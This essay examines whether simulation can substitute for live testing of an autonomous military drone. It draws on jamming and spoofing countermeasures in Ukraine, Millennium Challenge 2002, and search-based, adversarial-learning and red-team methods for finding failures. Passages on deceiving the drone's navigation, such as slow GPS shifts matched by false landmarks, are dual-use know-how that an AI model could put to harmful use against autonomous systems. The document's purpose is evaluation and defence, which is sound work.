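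The pace of countermeasures depends heavily on what the enemy has to change. Moving a jammer to another frequency can take days or weeks, but Russia took a year or more to effectively counter the Patriot, and the truck raid took 18 months to prepare. The pace also depends on how well forces share lessons. *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that Russia had moved slightly ahead in tactical adaptation by 2025, partly because it recorded successful methods and distributed them along the whole front.

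Both sides keep adapting, so a slow fix does as much harm as a fast countermeasure. According to Patt, Ukrainian units that can reprogram their own drones achieve an efficiency of about 50 percent, while those that depend on companies for changes struggle to reach 20 percent.

### The cases side by side

The last column of the table asks whether testers could have put the enemy's change into a simulation, given what people knew beforehand.

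| System | What changed | Time | Effect | Could a simulation have held it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excalibur shells | Russian GPS jamming | Six weeks to several months | Hit rate fell from 50–70% to under 10% | Yes, with the right jammer strength and numbers |
| JDAM bombs | GPS jamming, then more of it after a repair | Weeks, then about two months | Misses of 20 meters to over a kilometer, but over 60% hits for much of 2023 | Yes, as above |
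| HIMARS rockets | GPS jamming | By the war's second year | Misses of 15 meters or more | Yes, as above |
| Small American drones | Jamming, possibly present from the start | Unclear | Lost and off-course drones, no published rate | Yes |
| Jammers used against drones | Control through optical fiber | About three months for a radio, unclear for fiber | No effect on drones with a cable | Yes, if it allowed drones without radio |
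| Russian air base defenses | Drones launched from nearby trucks | 18 months of planning | At least ten bombers destroyed | Only if somebody thought of it |
| Patriot in 1991 | Scuds broke up by accident | From the start | At least 45% of interceptors fired at debris or false targets | Yes, with data on the breakup |
| Patriot in 2025 | New flight paths, perhaps better decoys | One to two years | Reported interceptions fell from 37% to 6%, for all air defenses | Flight paths yes, decoy software only with good intelligence |

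Most of the answers are yes, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. If the drone's future enemies behave like those in the table, most of its losses will come from threats that testers could have named, and better threat models would considerably raise the limit on what simulation can show. Only the truck raid is clearly a threat that nobody on a typical test team would have listed.

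But "could have" is generous, because the column relies on hindsight. If a team had simulated Excalibur against a hundred levels of jamming in 2014, it would have learned the level at which the shell starts to fail. That is valuable, but officials would still have had to forecast which level Russia would reach by 2023. The cases are also skewed toward sudden failures with an identifiable cause, because journalists and analysts write more about those than about weapons that keep working, like the GBU-39.

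### Autonomy as an answer to jamming

Armies have adopted onboard autonomy partly because of the failures in the table. A drone that can find its own way does not need a radio link, so it can keep flying when the enemy jams the link. Britain's Storm Shadow cruise missile has held up better against jamming than purely satellite-guided weapons, according to Ukrainian officials, because it has two other ways to navigate, including comparing the terrain below with a stored map. An autonomous drone's camera does a similar job.

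Shield AI's V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone that can fly without GPS or a remote pilot, is the best documented recent success. The company's co-founder, Brandon Tseng, told GovExec (2024) that it flew within 1,000 meters of jammers in a live test in June 2024 and was unaffected. Skeptics in NATO and the United States insisted on a trial against the real enemy, because every other drone had failed such tests. The V-BAT then operated successfully in heavily jammed airspace over Ukraine, according to DroneXL (2024), which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. A Ukrainian operator backed up Tseng's account, but the public accounts don't give the number of flights or the share that succeeded.

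A serious objection to using the wartime record as a case against autonomy is that officials usually have to choose between an autonomous drone and one flown by a pilot over a radio link, and jamming has already defeated many of the piloted ones. A drone that receives no radio commands can't be defeated by jamming its command link, even with future jammers, so its makers can justify a lower value of u for such attacks.

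An enemy that has trouble jamming a weapon can still use other countermeasures, such as smoke and gunfire. Russia has had trouble jamming Storm Shadow, but its air defenses have intercepted some of the missiles.

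## Whether live testing escapes the same limit

Excalibur met its accuracy requirement in a live test that included jamming, but its hit rate still fell sharply in Ukraine. Cases like this give defenders of simulation a strong reply, because a live test also contains only the threats that planners thought of and could bring to the range. On this view, the objection applies to every test before a war and gives officials no reason to rely less on simulation and more on live testing.

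### What test ranges can't present

Many realistic live tests are impossible because test ranges lack the equipment. In its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E found that no American range had enough transmitters and threat surrogates, in number or variety, to reproduce the radar, GPS and data-link jammers of an enemy of roughly equal military strength. The shortage affected all assessments of electronic warfare systems. The drone would probably face fewer and simpler jammers on the range than in a war against a major power.

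The next annual report, from March 2026, omits that finding. DOT&E instead recommends that the Pentagon invest in more transmitters and more kinds of surrogates. The omission may only reflect a change of format, since most of the chapter now consists of recommendations, and DOT&E doesn't describe any purchase that closed the gap.

The surrogates that ranges do have can also be wrong. Most of the equipment that imitates enemy radars copies only their signals, according to the fiscal 2024 report. It leaves out the processing that a modern radar uses to follow a target and resist jamming. Such a surrogate is a physical model of the threat, and it can omit things just as a software model can.

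The Navy's supersonic target missile, the GQM-163, can't copy the evasive maneuvers or steep dives of some anti-ship missiles. The Navy has also tested torpedoes against American countermeasures, which work differently from foreign ones. Some of these gaps are closing. The Navy is looking for ways to make the GQM-163 more agile, and in fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency used a hypersonic target in a flight mission for the first time.

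The Pentagon treats such mismatches as normal. DOT&E's *Test Limitations*, a sample text for people who write test plans, describes an imaginary ship-launched missile called Sea Shark. The targets available for testing it don't fully match real anti-ship missiles in speed, altitude, maneuverability or countermeasures, so they may not stress Sea Shark as much as a real attack would. The sample's first remedy is to simulate Sea Shark against all expected speeds and altitudes, which covers more of the known threat than the live test does, and then check the simulation against live results. The second is to buy a better target.

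Law and secrecy restrict live tests further. Aviation rules sometimes limit how often testers can jam and spoof GPS, or prevent them from doing so on several ranges at once. DOT&E also cites security as a reason some tests can't take place on the main ranges. Anyone with a suitable receiver can record a signal sent through open air, so a live test might show an enemy how the drone reacts to jamming before it enters service.

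### The F-35 and the Joint Simulation Environment

The F-35's tests are a well-documented case of officials relying on simulation because the test ranges were too limited. The fighter has a human pilot, so the tests reveal little about autonomy. The test plan required 64 trials in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), where pilots in ground-based cockpits fly against computer-generated enemy aircraft and air defenses. DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* says the JSE allowed realistic, dense-threat scenarios that testers couldn't complete in the open air, and credits it with making an adequate test possible.

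Building the JSE took far longer than planned. The simulator was already well behind schedule when testers finished the required flights over the Nevada range in September 2019, according to DOT&E. Two years later, validation work was still delaying the trials, and DOT&E could give no date for them. Pilots completed the last trial on 21 September 2023, by which time the manufacturer had built more than 900 of the aircraft, Breaking Defense (2023) reported. Technical problems and the pandemic both contributed to the delays.

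The program certified the JSE as ready while 65 deficiencies remained, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*. DOT&E issued its report on the whole test in February 2024, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production the next month. DOT&E classified the report, so outsiders can't tell how the F-35 performed in the 64 trials or whether the deficiencies affected the results.

A redacted version describes some problems in the open-air trials. According to POGO's *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, testers had trouble launching four F-35s together because too many were out of service for maintenance, and the shortage made some tests invalid. A simulator in which every aircraft is always ready to fly would not have revealed the shortage.

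The JSE's threat models are also incomplete. DOT&E's fiscal 2024 report found shortfalls in the models of current and future air, ground and naval threats. The fiscal 2025 report recommends adding aircraft, transmitters and weapons so that the JSE can represent the first night of a war with a peer or near-peer enemy.

Even the simulated F-35 lags behind the real one. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the next version of the aircraft model represents software that developers first flew in December 2021, but the model is not due to be accredited until fiscal 2027. DOT&E called it unacceptable that the program had ordered only one more version beyond the release due in 2026. If the drone's simulator lagged as far behind, testers would be using outdated models of both the drone and the enemy.

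The JSE also depends on live flying. On some ranges, instruments track real aircraft while computers calculate in real time whether a simulated missile would have hit them. DOT&E considers the recordings from these flights essential to the JSE's accuracy, so a program that cut its live flights to pay for simulation would also lose the data it needs to check the simulator.

### What live tests add

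On a real range, nobody has to program the physics. If the opposing crew lays smoke, the drone's camera sees real smoke, whether or not anyone knows how to model it. Wind may tear a hole in the smoke just when the crew needs it, or a hangar may reflect the jammer's signal and confuse the receiver. Operators also make mistakes that programmers might not think of, such as launching the drone from under a tree. According to DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, the conditions in operational tests "routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes".

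These advantages don't help with threats that aren't on the range. But a live test can reveal an unlisted threat when the people playing the enemy are free to come up with one.

A well-known example is a small trial in DARPA's Squad X program, which was developing a system to detect people approaching a group of soldiers. For six days, eight Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, they tried to touch it without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him as he walked.

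The story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), as reported in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. Scharre, who writes on military technology, heard it from Phil Root, a senior DARPA official. Root's position makes it credible, but it is one person's recollection. There appears to be no public test report that would show how often the system detected people who walked normally, or how it performed after engineers added the new tricks to its training data. Scharre cautioned that the trial did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detection systems have improved much since then.

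The first six days are as informative as the seventh because nobody discovered the weakness during them, even though the Marines, the robot and the surroundings were all real. The Marines had been walking as they were asked to. They found the weakness once they had a goal and could choose how to reach it. They needed about a day and no knowledge of the software, whereas the attackers that beat KataGo needed an enormous number of practice games.

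### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organizers often have practical reasons to restrict a free opponent, as they did in Millennium Challenge 2002, an American exercise that cost $250 million, ran from 24 July to 15 August and involved more than 13,500 troops. Nine sites had live forces and 17 had simulations, and the organizers linked 42 computer models. U.S. Joint Forces Command used a scenario set in 2007 to assess new ideas for winning wars quickly. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy side, Red, against the American side, Blue.

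Van Riper expected Blue to intercept Red's communications, so he sent sensitive messages by courier and had control towers signal aircraft with lights. After Blue issued an ultimatum, Red struck first with aircraft, boats and missiles, and sank much of Blue's simulated fleet. A retired naval officer who assessed the damage counted major warships and amphibious ships among the losses, but the exercise's controllers ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of those types. According to Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the controllers had worked out how many ships Blue needed to continue. The account remained secret until the Pentagon declassified part of it in 2024, according to the National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024).

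Van Riper listed many other restrictions. Red couldn't begin major attacks between 9 p.m. and 9 a.m., attack Blue's forces as they deployed before the exercise, or use chemical weapons. From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and sent orders directly to Red's forces. Red had to switch on some of its air defense radars so that Blue could find and bomb them, and the controllers planned to turn off any that survived. Later, when Blue couldn't gather enough force to take four islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of the islands surrender. Van Riper concluded that after 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy.

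General Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, answered the criticism in a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Some of the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but the exercise didn't have the time or space for that. Kernan said that an experiment needs certain events to happen, and that he regretted using the words "free play". He accepted that much of the criticism was valid from Red's point of view, but denied that anyone had decided the outcome in advance.

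Kernan also gave a technical explanation for the sinking. Real ships in the exercise had to use approved training lanes close to shore, and the computer moved the simulated fleet to match them. This put Blue's ships within sight of the enemy, when they would normally have stayed over the horizon. Their simulated self-defense systems had also been firing on civilian ships and aircraft, so the organizers had turned the systems off.

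This is a good reason not to treat the sinking as a forecast of a real battle. Van Riper's report describes another such error, which prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the naval expert removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship. Other errors favored Blue, which fired 67 more interceptors of one type than could have existed by 2007.

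Even with Kernan's explanation, the results from the rest of the exercise can't show how a plan performs against an adaptive enemy if controllers kept the enemy from adapting. Two members of teams that worked on the enemy side wrote in War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming* that the organizers restored Blue's fleet several times, and each time took capabilities away from Red until Blue could hold its own. The organizers had promised to include the earlier results in their analysis but did not. The staff who had developed the ideas under test also supervised both sides and the controllers. Even so, the U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* called the exercise "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date".

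The surprise attack on the fleet was simulated, but many of the restrictions that followed were meant to accommodate live forces. Kernan told reporters that he would prefer to run many such experiments in simulation, because the organizers can stop, reset and try again without wasting troops' time. Adding real equipment can therefore make a test less realistic in one respect, if it restricts the enemy's choices.

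### Scripted enemies and free ones

People who compare simulated and live tests often have a second difference in mind, which is whether the enemy follows a script. The two differences are separate, and tests of all four kinds exist:

| | Scripted enemy | Enemy free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated** | Two simulated jammers follow fixed rules | Van Riper's forces attack the simulated fleet |
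| **Live** | A crew switches on a real jammer at set times | Marines approach the robot under a cardboard box |

Replacing a simulated jammer with a real one corrects mistakes about physics, but the objection's central premise is that an enemy picks its actions after seeing what the system handles badly. A scripted live test has no such enemy, so defenders of simulation are right that the objection applies to it almost as much as to a scripted simulation. Giving more weight to scripted live flights and less to scripted simulation would do little to answer the objection, which depends mainly on whether the enemy is scripted or free to choose its actions.

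The difference between simulated and live tests still matters when the enemy is free to choose its tactics, because players in a simulator can take only the actions that the program allows. If simulated Marines can only walk, crouch and crawl, none of them will ever pick up a box. On a range, safety rules, the law and the available equipment limit what players can do. A team told to stop the drone by any safe means could discover the ambush at the river bend. The team couldn't fire shotguns at the drone, but it could prove it had a clear shot by filming the drone passing overhead. A simulator, however, lets players jam satellite navigation over a city, which no range would permit.

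Live free play is slow, so testers get few attempts. One success would prove that the drone has a weakness, but suppose ten teams, working independently, each spend a week trying to defeat it and all fail. The testers can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the next team of this kind has less than about a 26 percent chance of succeeding, which is weak evidence that the drone has no weakness.

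The teams are also unlikely to be fully independent, because soldiers from the same army share training and assumptions. In Millennium Challenge, the controllers' staff assumed that Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones once Blue had destroyed its communications network. Van Riper had planned to avoid both, and had to brief the controllers in detail before they dropped the assumption. A team playing the enemy also lacks any secret equipment that the real enemy has. Free play therefore justifies more confidence, but still only up to a limit.

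Officials can still use the distinction when they assign credit. If the drone's program office proposes to replace forty scripted live flights with simulation, they should ask mainly whether the simulator reproduces the physics well and enough live flights remain to check it. If the office proposes to replace a week of free play with scripted simulation, they should object much more strongly, because no number of scripted runs can provide the same evidence.

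### Continuous assessment and a smaller test office

Even a good live test against a free enemy shows only what that enemy could do at the time. Congress requested *Test and Evaluation* (2024) from the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon. The board found that rapidly growing enemy capabilities were straining a system that ties testing to the purchase of a weapon. It called for continuous development and testing, and continuous assessment of what adversaries can do.

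The board also noted that the military learns a lot about a system after formal testing ends and recommended closing the gap between operational testing and training. This could make free play cheaper, because large training exercises often already have a human opponent and the drone's testers could collect data there without organizing a separate event. The opponent would need permission to target the drone, and an exercise built around other training goals might not allow that.

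Someone outside the program also has to check how freely the enemy force could act. In Millennium Challenge, people with a stake in the new ideas controlled the exercise. DOT&E is supposed to check American weapons independently, but Defense Secretary Hegseth's reorganization in May 2025 cut its staff by about 74 percent and its budget by almost 80 percent, according to Senator Warren's office. DOT&E has since regained some positions. It is unclear how much this budget cut overlaps with the two-thirds cut the administration has proposed.

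In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and said the changes would improve the forces' "lethality, readiness, and efficiency," Scanlon reported. The savings are a benefit if the lost work was redundant, and GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO that losing people and expertise made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

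Staff losses can also disrupt tests elsewhere that depend on skilled people to attack a system. In fiscal 2025, testers carried out only three of nine planned cybersecurity tests on the F-35. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II* attributes the delays mainly to departures from the cybersecurity test team, which belongs to the aircraft's operational testers, not DOT&E.

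## Using simulation to look for threats nobody listed

Defenders of simulation reply that testers can use it to discover threats as well as to rehearse known ones. Live free play gives testers only a few attempts to beat the drone, while a simulator allows thousands overnight, and the simulated jammers can follow different rules in each run.

The reply is strongest where testers know what an enemy can do but not what it will choose. The Defense Systems Information Analysis Center (DSIAC), a Pentagon information service, warns that an adversary's real-world behavior is often impossible to model precisely. But if a jamming crew can switch on at either 15 kilometers or 3, a program that looks for weaknesses can try both and keep the one that hurts the drone more, without predicting which the crew will choose.

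### Searching for bad combinations

In search-based testing, an algorithm varies the conditions of a simulated flight to find failures. Testers supply a simulator, the drone's software, a list of conditions the algorithm may change, and a way to score how close each flight came to failing. In a simple version, the algorithm runs a batch of flights, keeps the conditions from those that scored closest to failure, alters them slightly and runs another batch. Engineers can replay the failed flights it finds.

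For the drone, testers might let the algorithm choose a jammer's position, power and switch-on time, and score each flight by how far from the target area it ends. With 2,500 positions, 10 power levels and 60 switch-on times, one jammer has 1.5 million possible settings. If only 15 of them defeat the drone, 10,000 random flights have about a 10 percent chance of including any of them. A guided search can do much better if settings close to those 15 also cause large errors, because it can keep moving toward settings that cause larger errors.

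Such a search might find that a weak jammer behind a ridge does more damage than a strong one in the open. The strong jammer blocks the satellite signal completely, so the drone switches to its camera and keeps using it. The weak jammer reaches the drone only through gaps in the ridge, so the satellite signal comes and goes and the software keeps switching between receiver and camera. The drone then reaches a large lake with a bad position estimate and no landmarks below to correct it. Nobody on the team had thought of this combination, although the simulator contained every part of it.

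Adaptive stress testing is a form of search that looks for the most likely way to fail. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as:

maximize P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ), subject to sₜ ∈ E

Each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance that the algorithm chooses, and E is the set of failures, such as collisions. The simulator needs only three functions: one to reset it, one to advance it by a step, and one to report whether the run has failed or reached its time limit. The algorithm learns by trial and error which disturbances lead toward failure. It doesn't need the source code of the drone's navigation software, so a contractor could hand that software over as a sealed program.

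*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The results contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, so civil aviation officials have given this kind of search some credit.

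Testers would have to change the method for war. The ACAS X study treated some failures as extremely unlikely, including one in which an aircraft suddenly accelerates up or down toward another, because pilots do not normally fly that way. An enemy might fly that way on purpose. For enemy actions, the drone's testers could replace likelihood with an estimate of how much equipment and time each action would take and how much risk the enemy would run.

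Counting failures can also mislead. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that the original stress-testing method tends to rediscover the same types of failure and to pick situations in which no driver could have avoided a crash. They got more varied and useful results by building knowledge of driving into the search. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) compared tools on a version of ACAS X for drones. One existing tool recorded 183 failures, only 9 of them distinct, and another recorded 268, 17 of them distinct. The paper's own tool covered more of the possible situations and found about 54 distinct failures.

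A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated an attacker who shifts one drone's GPS reading by 5 or 10 meters. The other drones try to keep formation with it, and one of them hits an obstacle or a neighbor. Their first tool found such attacks in 48.8 percent of missions under one swarm-control algorithm and in none under another. A second tool, which chose its targets differently, found them in 86.5 percent of missions under the algorithm where the first had found none. The second tool's success rate was about seven times that of a random search.

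That study covered spoofing, but only with a constant false offset, a fixed obstacle and no wind. In *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose a broader effort. They want to adapt OpenSBT, a search tool that engineers have used on automatic emergency braking in cars, to look for failures in a military drone's navigation or target recognition under jamming and spoofing. They describe tests under these conditions as "next steps" and report no results from them. The search algorithm may well transfer easily, as they argue, but testers would also need trustworthy models of jammers, spoofers and receivers for it to search over.

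### How many simulated failures are real

A simulated failure may come from a fault in the simulator, and the best check is to repeat it on real hardware. Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) did this with a search-and-rescue drone system in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*. Their program ran 11,160 simulated tests in 248 hours, varying flight modes, pilot commands, delays and sensor interference. Of these, 77 ended in failure, which the team grouped into 11 cases: seven flaws in how the drone changed flight modes, one fault in the underlying autopilot and three false alarms.

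The system's developers had found only one of the seven flaws in 18 months of ordinary work, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The researchers then tested six of the flaws on real drones. Four reappeared, and one of these nearly caused a crash. The two that did not reappear involved geofences (virtual boundaries that a drone must not cross), which the simulator seems to have modeled poorly.

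A simulator can also lack flaws that the real system has. *HIFuzz* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a bug that spoiled about one in seven real take-offs for several months but never appeared in simulation, so a search there would not have found it however long it ran.

Testers can reduce both problems by using the simulator to choose which live tests to run. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs many simulations and a few of the trials those simulations are meant to predict, learns where the two disagree, and uses this to choose the next trials. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling did with the same number of trials. The benefit depended on the simulator. It was small in a task where the correlation between simulated results and trial outcomes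 was about 0.15, and clearer in one where it was about 0.5. In three of the four tasks, however, the trials used another simulation or recorded data rather than live tests.

In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) use a similar idea with two simulators. They find failures in a crude, fast simulator and then adapt them to a detailed one. This takes far fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching there from the start. The drone's testers could search on a flat map first and add ridges and reflections only around the failures.

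### Opponents that learn

Testers can also train a learned opponent to beat the drone, as researchers did against KataGo. This requires a simulator, a copy of the drone's software, a set of enemy actions and a reward for making the drone fail. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) describes how engineers train the two sides in rounds. They hold the attacker fixed while the aircraft's controller learns, then hold the controller fixed while the attacker learns. Each side's gain is the other's loss:

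R(attacker) = −R(controller)

After several rounds, the engineers have a tougher controller, a trained attacker and recordings of the attacks that worked. The trained attacker can react during a flight, whereas a basic search fixes its settings beforehand.

A failed attack may just mean that the attacker was badly trained. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 attackers, each with different training settings, against six defended programs. Earlier studies typically used fewer attackers, sometimes as few as 30. The settings that worked best against one defense generally did not work best against another, so testers have to tune attackers for each system. According to *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the field also lacks a consistent measure of how varied an attacker's strategies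 are, which makes a drone's success against a test attacker hard to interpret.

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones that had trained against each other sometimes responded badly or crashed when an opponent flew erratically or hovered. In the Go experiments, new attackers often beat defenses that had stopped earlier ones. A test team should therefore freeze the finished drone software and train many new attackers against it.

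### Red teams and AI-generated tactics

A red team, a group that tries to defeat a system as an enemy would, can also work inside a simulator. Its members need controls for the enemy's equipment, a realistic view of what the enemy would see, and time to replay flights and try again. They produce a list of tactics that worked, such as Van Riper's attack on the simulated fleet in 2002. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends dedicated red teams to look for weaknesses in autonomous systems already in service. The same people could look for weaknesses in a simulator before a system is fielded.

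A red team can run far fewer simulated flights than an algorithm, and its members may share the testers' assumptions. But people can ask for an action that the simulator doesn't offer. If a sergeant wants to hang a net across a valley and the simulator has no way to do it, the team has found a missing variable. Testers should record such requests, since they may be more valuable than the flights.

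AI models can produce many more suggestions. In *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), AI agents propose flaws in open-source drone autopilots and then write simulator tests for them. For a sample of 50 proposals, the agents produced a valid test for 36 on the first attempt and for 46 within three attempts. A test counted as valid if it ran and matched the proposal, so these figures don't show how many flaws were real. In three of the four failures, the test did not match the proposal. Some proposals, for example, called for malformed messages, but the agent used a standard interface that could not send them.

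Those proposals concern software flaws, and there is less evidence on battlefield tactics. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that its AI-generated enemy is 85 percent realistic when compared with known doctrine and introduces surprises in 12 percent of scenarios. A model scores higher on the first measure by resembling the enemy that analysts already know. The second figure is of little use to testers until somebody checks that the surprises would work.

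That check requires physics, but *IFPV* (2026) finds that many wargames built on language models concentrate on strategy and narrative and neglect how units move and how weapons engage. Some use the language model to judge the result, without a close link to a detailed simulator. For the drone, a language model could suggest a hundred ways to fool the camera, but the testers would still have to simulate or build each one.

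### The limit set by coded actions

Search algorithms, learned opponents and red teams can carry out only the actions that programmers have coded. That set can be enormous. Adding a second jammer to the earlier example turns 1.5 million settings into more than a trillion pairs, but even a perfect search of them finds only the worst that two jammers can do.

Suppose the enemy paints a false road junction on a canvas sheet to mislead the camera. The simulator draws the ground from stored images and has no variable for a decoy, so the search can't produce one. The search also can't produce the shotgun ambush at the river bend, because nothing in the simulator can shoot. The search might rate the bend as one of the safest points on the route, because the camera finds a reliable match there.

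If a red team or an AI model suggests the sheet, engineers can add it to the simulation, but no search result applies to it until the engineers have a validated model of how the sheet looks from above in different light.

Search is still useful within this limit, since programmers could have coded most of the countermeasures seen in Ukraine into a simulation. It is a good response to the criticism that simulations only replay a script, but not to the criticism that they leave things out.

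### Testing the effect instead of the cause

Effect-level testing avoids part of this limit because testers don't have to model the enemy's device. They list what the drone depends on, such as satellite positioning, camera images and radio links, and how each can go wrong. The program then removes or corrupts one of these during a simulated flight. This measures how much disruption the drone can tolerate. For example, it might still reach the target area after 12 minutes without satellite navigation, but not after 20.

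One simulated effect can stand for many causes, including some that nobody has invented:

| Simulated effect | Some possible causes |
|---|---|
| Satellite position disappears | Known jammer, new jammer, damaged antenna, attack on the satellites |
| Camera picture goes blank | Smoke, fog, laser, mud on the lens |
| Camera finds no match | Lake, fresh snow, camouflaged landmarks, outdated images |
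| Commands from the operator stop | Jamming, destroyed relay, broken radio |

A simulator with no model of smoke can still show what happens when smoke completely blocks the camera's view. But it can't show how often an enemy will achieve this, or what the camera will detect through thin smoke that hides only half the landmarks.

Chambers and colleagues found one of their seven flaws in this way. When they added noise to the simulated satellite position, the drone switched back and forth between landing and take-off modes. The flaw matters whether the noise comes from a jammer or a faulty receiver. It was the one flaw they left out of their field tests, because they couldn't easily control satellite conditions outdoors, so simulation provided evidence that would have been hard to get from a live test.

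A defense that works against one attack does not always work against another. *ASGARD* (2026) trained a new drone defense and an earlier one on attacks that corrupted the drone's pitch commands, which tilt it forward or back, and then tested both on three kinds of corrupted command that were not used in training. The new defense finished 77 percent of missions and crashed in 7 percent, while the earlier one finished 49 percent and crashed in 35 percent. The earlier defense finished 80 percent of missions under one of the unfamiliar attacks but only 18 percent under another, which corrupted the commands that tilt the drone sideways.

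So the list of effects has to be thorough. One way to build it is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the Department of Defense guidebook recommends for finding hazards. Analysts map every command and feedback signal in a system, then ask what happens if a command is missing, is given when it shouldn't be, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or ends too soon. The guidebook describes a case in which experts did this for an aircraft flown by a neural network after it had passed the mandatory safety reviews. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The guidebook cautions that results vary with the analysts' skill.

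### Healthy signals and missing combinations

Effect-level testing works best when the effect is obvious, like a blank picture, and is much weaker against deception that leaves every signal looking normal. Yao and colleagues note that most defenses against spoofing ignore shifts of up to 10 meters, because ordinary satellite navigation errors can be as large. An enemy could slowly shift the position the drone gets from satellite navigation and lay out false landmarks that are wrong by the same amount. The receiver and the camera would then give matching positions, and the motion sensors, whose errors grow over time, might be too imprecise to expose the deception. A test that only switches sensors off would not reveal this attack.

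Testers can feed in plausible false values, but there are too many to try them all. It helps to let a search algorithm choose the values directly, limited only by what the drone's checks would accept. The search then covers false readings from devices nobody has modeled. It still misses the net and the shotguns, which leave the drone's signals normal until it is too late to react.

Combinations of faults are the other weak point. Suppose the drone's software has six inputs, and each can be missing, noisy or plausibly wrong. That gives 18 single faults and 135 pairs. If each fault can start at any of ten points in the flight, there are 13,500 pairs, which testers running 10,000 flights a night could finish in two nights. But if any number of the six inputs can fail, there are about 890 million combinations, which would take more than 240 years at the same rate. Testers therefore normally have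 to stop at pairs or triples, or use a search to choose among the rest. An enemy may cause four effects at once with a single attack, such as an artillery strike combined with smoke, jamming and a cut radio link.

To claim credit for effect-level results, the program office has to estimate how many unmodeled threats would work through the effects on its list. Suppose analysts put the share at 80 percent, the drone fails in 10 percent of those cases, and the testers assume it always fails in the rest. The failure rate is then u = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28, instead of the worst case of 1. Engineers can defend the 10 percent with test data, but the 80 percent is a judgment about the enemy, and the true share will fall if the enemy learns which effects the drone survives and switches to others.

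## Operating limits, monitoring and retesting when the threat changes

Another reply is that simulated results have to be right about the enemy only until the next retest. Officials can approve the drone for the conditions its tests covered, watch for signs that those conditions no longer hold, and switch it to a safer mode when that happens. Engineers then repair the drone, testers retest it, and officials approve it again.

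### Approval within stated limits

Under this approach, the approval states where and how the drone may fly. It might allow missions against the two jammers in the threat model, over ground with plenty of landmarks, with at most 12 minutes between satellite fixes. Good simulated results under those conditions count as evidence only for those conditions. Officials can later extend the approval to cover smoke or longer gaps between fixes if the evidence supports it.

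The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems describes a similar method, task-based certification, and compares it to how trainees earn qualifications one at a time. Dynamic certification, which researchers proposed in 2022, also lets officials take permissions away. Officials keep a list of permitted uses, each paired with a context, and revise it throughout the system's life. The drone's list might include attacks on parked vehicles in open farmland with known jammers. If the enemy starts laying smoke there, officials can narrow or delete that entry without changing the others. A later account, the Cockrell School of Engineering's *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems*, describes the goal as continuously bounding and managing risk, without declaring a system absolutely safe.

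Developers of self-driving cars already specify the weather, roads and speeds a car is designed for, and derive tests from that description. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) considered whether the military could do the same for AI agents that help run operations from a headquarters. These agents plan their own steps, use software tools and remember earlier work. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, the researchers found no support for broad claims about how such systems behave. They thought narrower claims might be supportable once test methods mature, such as the claim that an agent can be trusted within a bounded mission envelope, meaning a specific role in a specific context.

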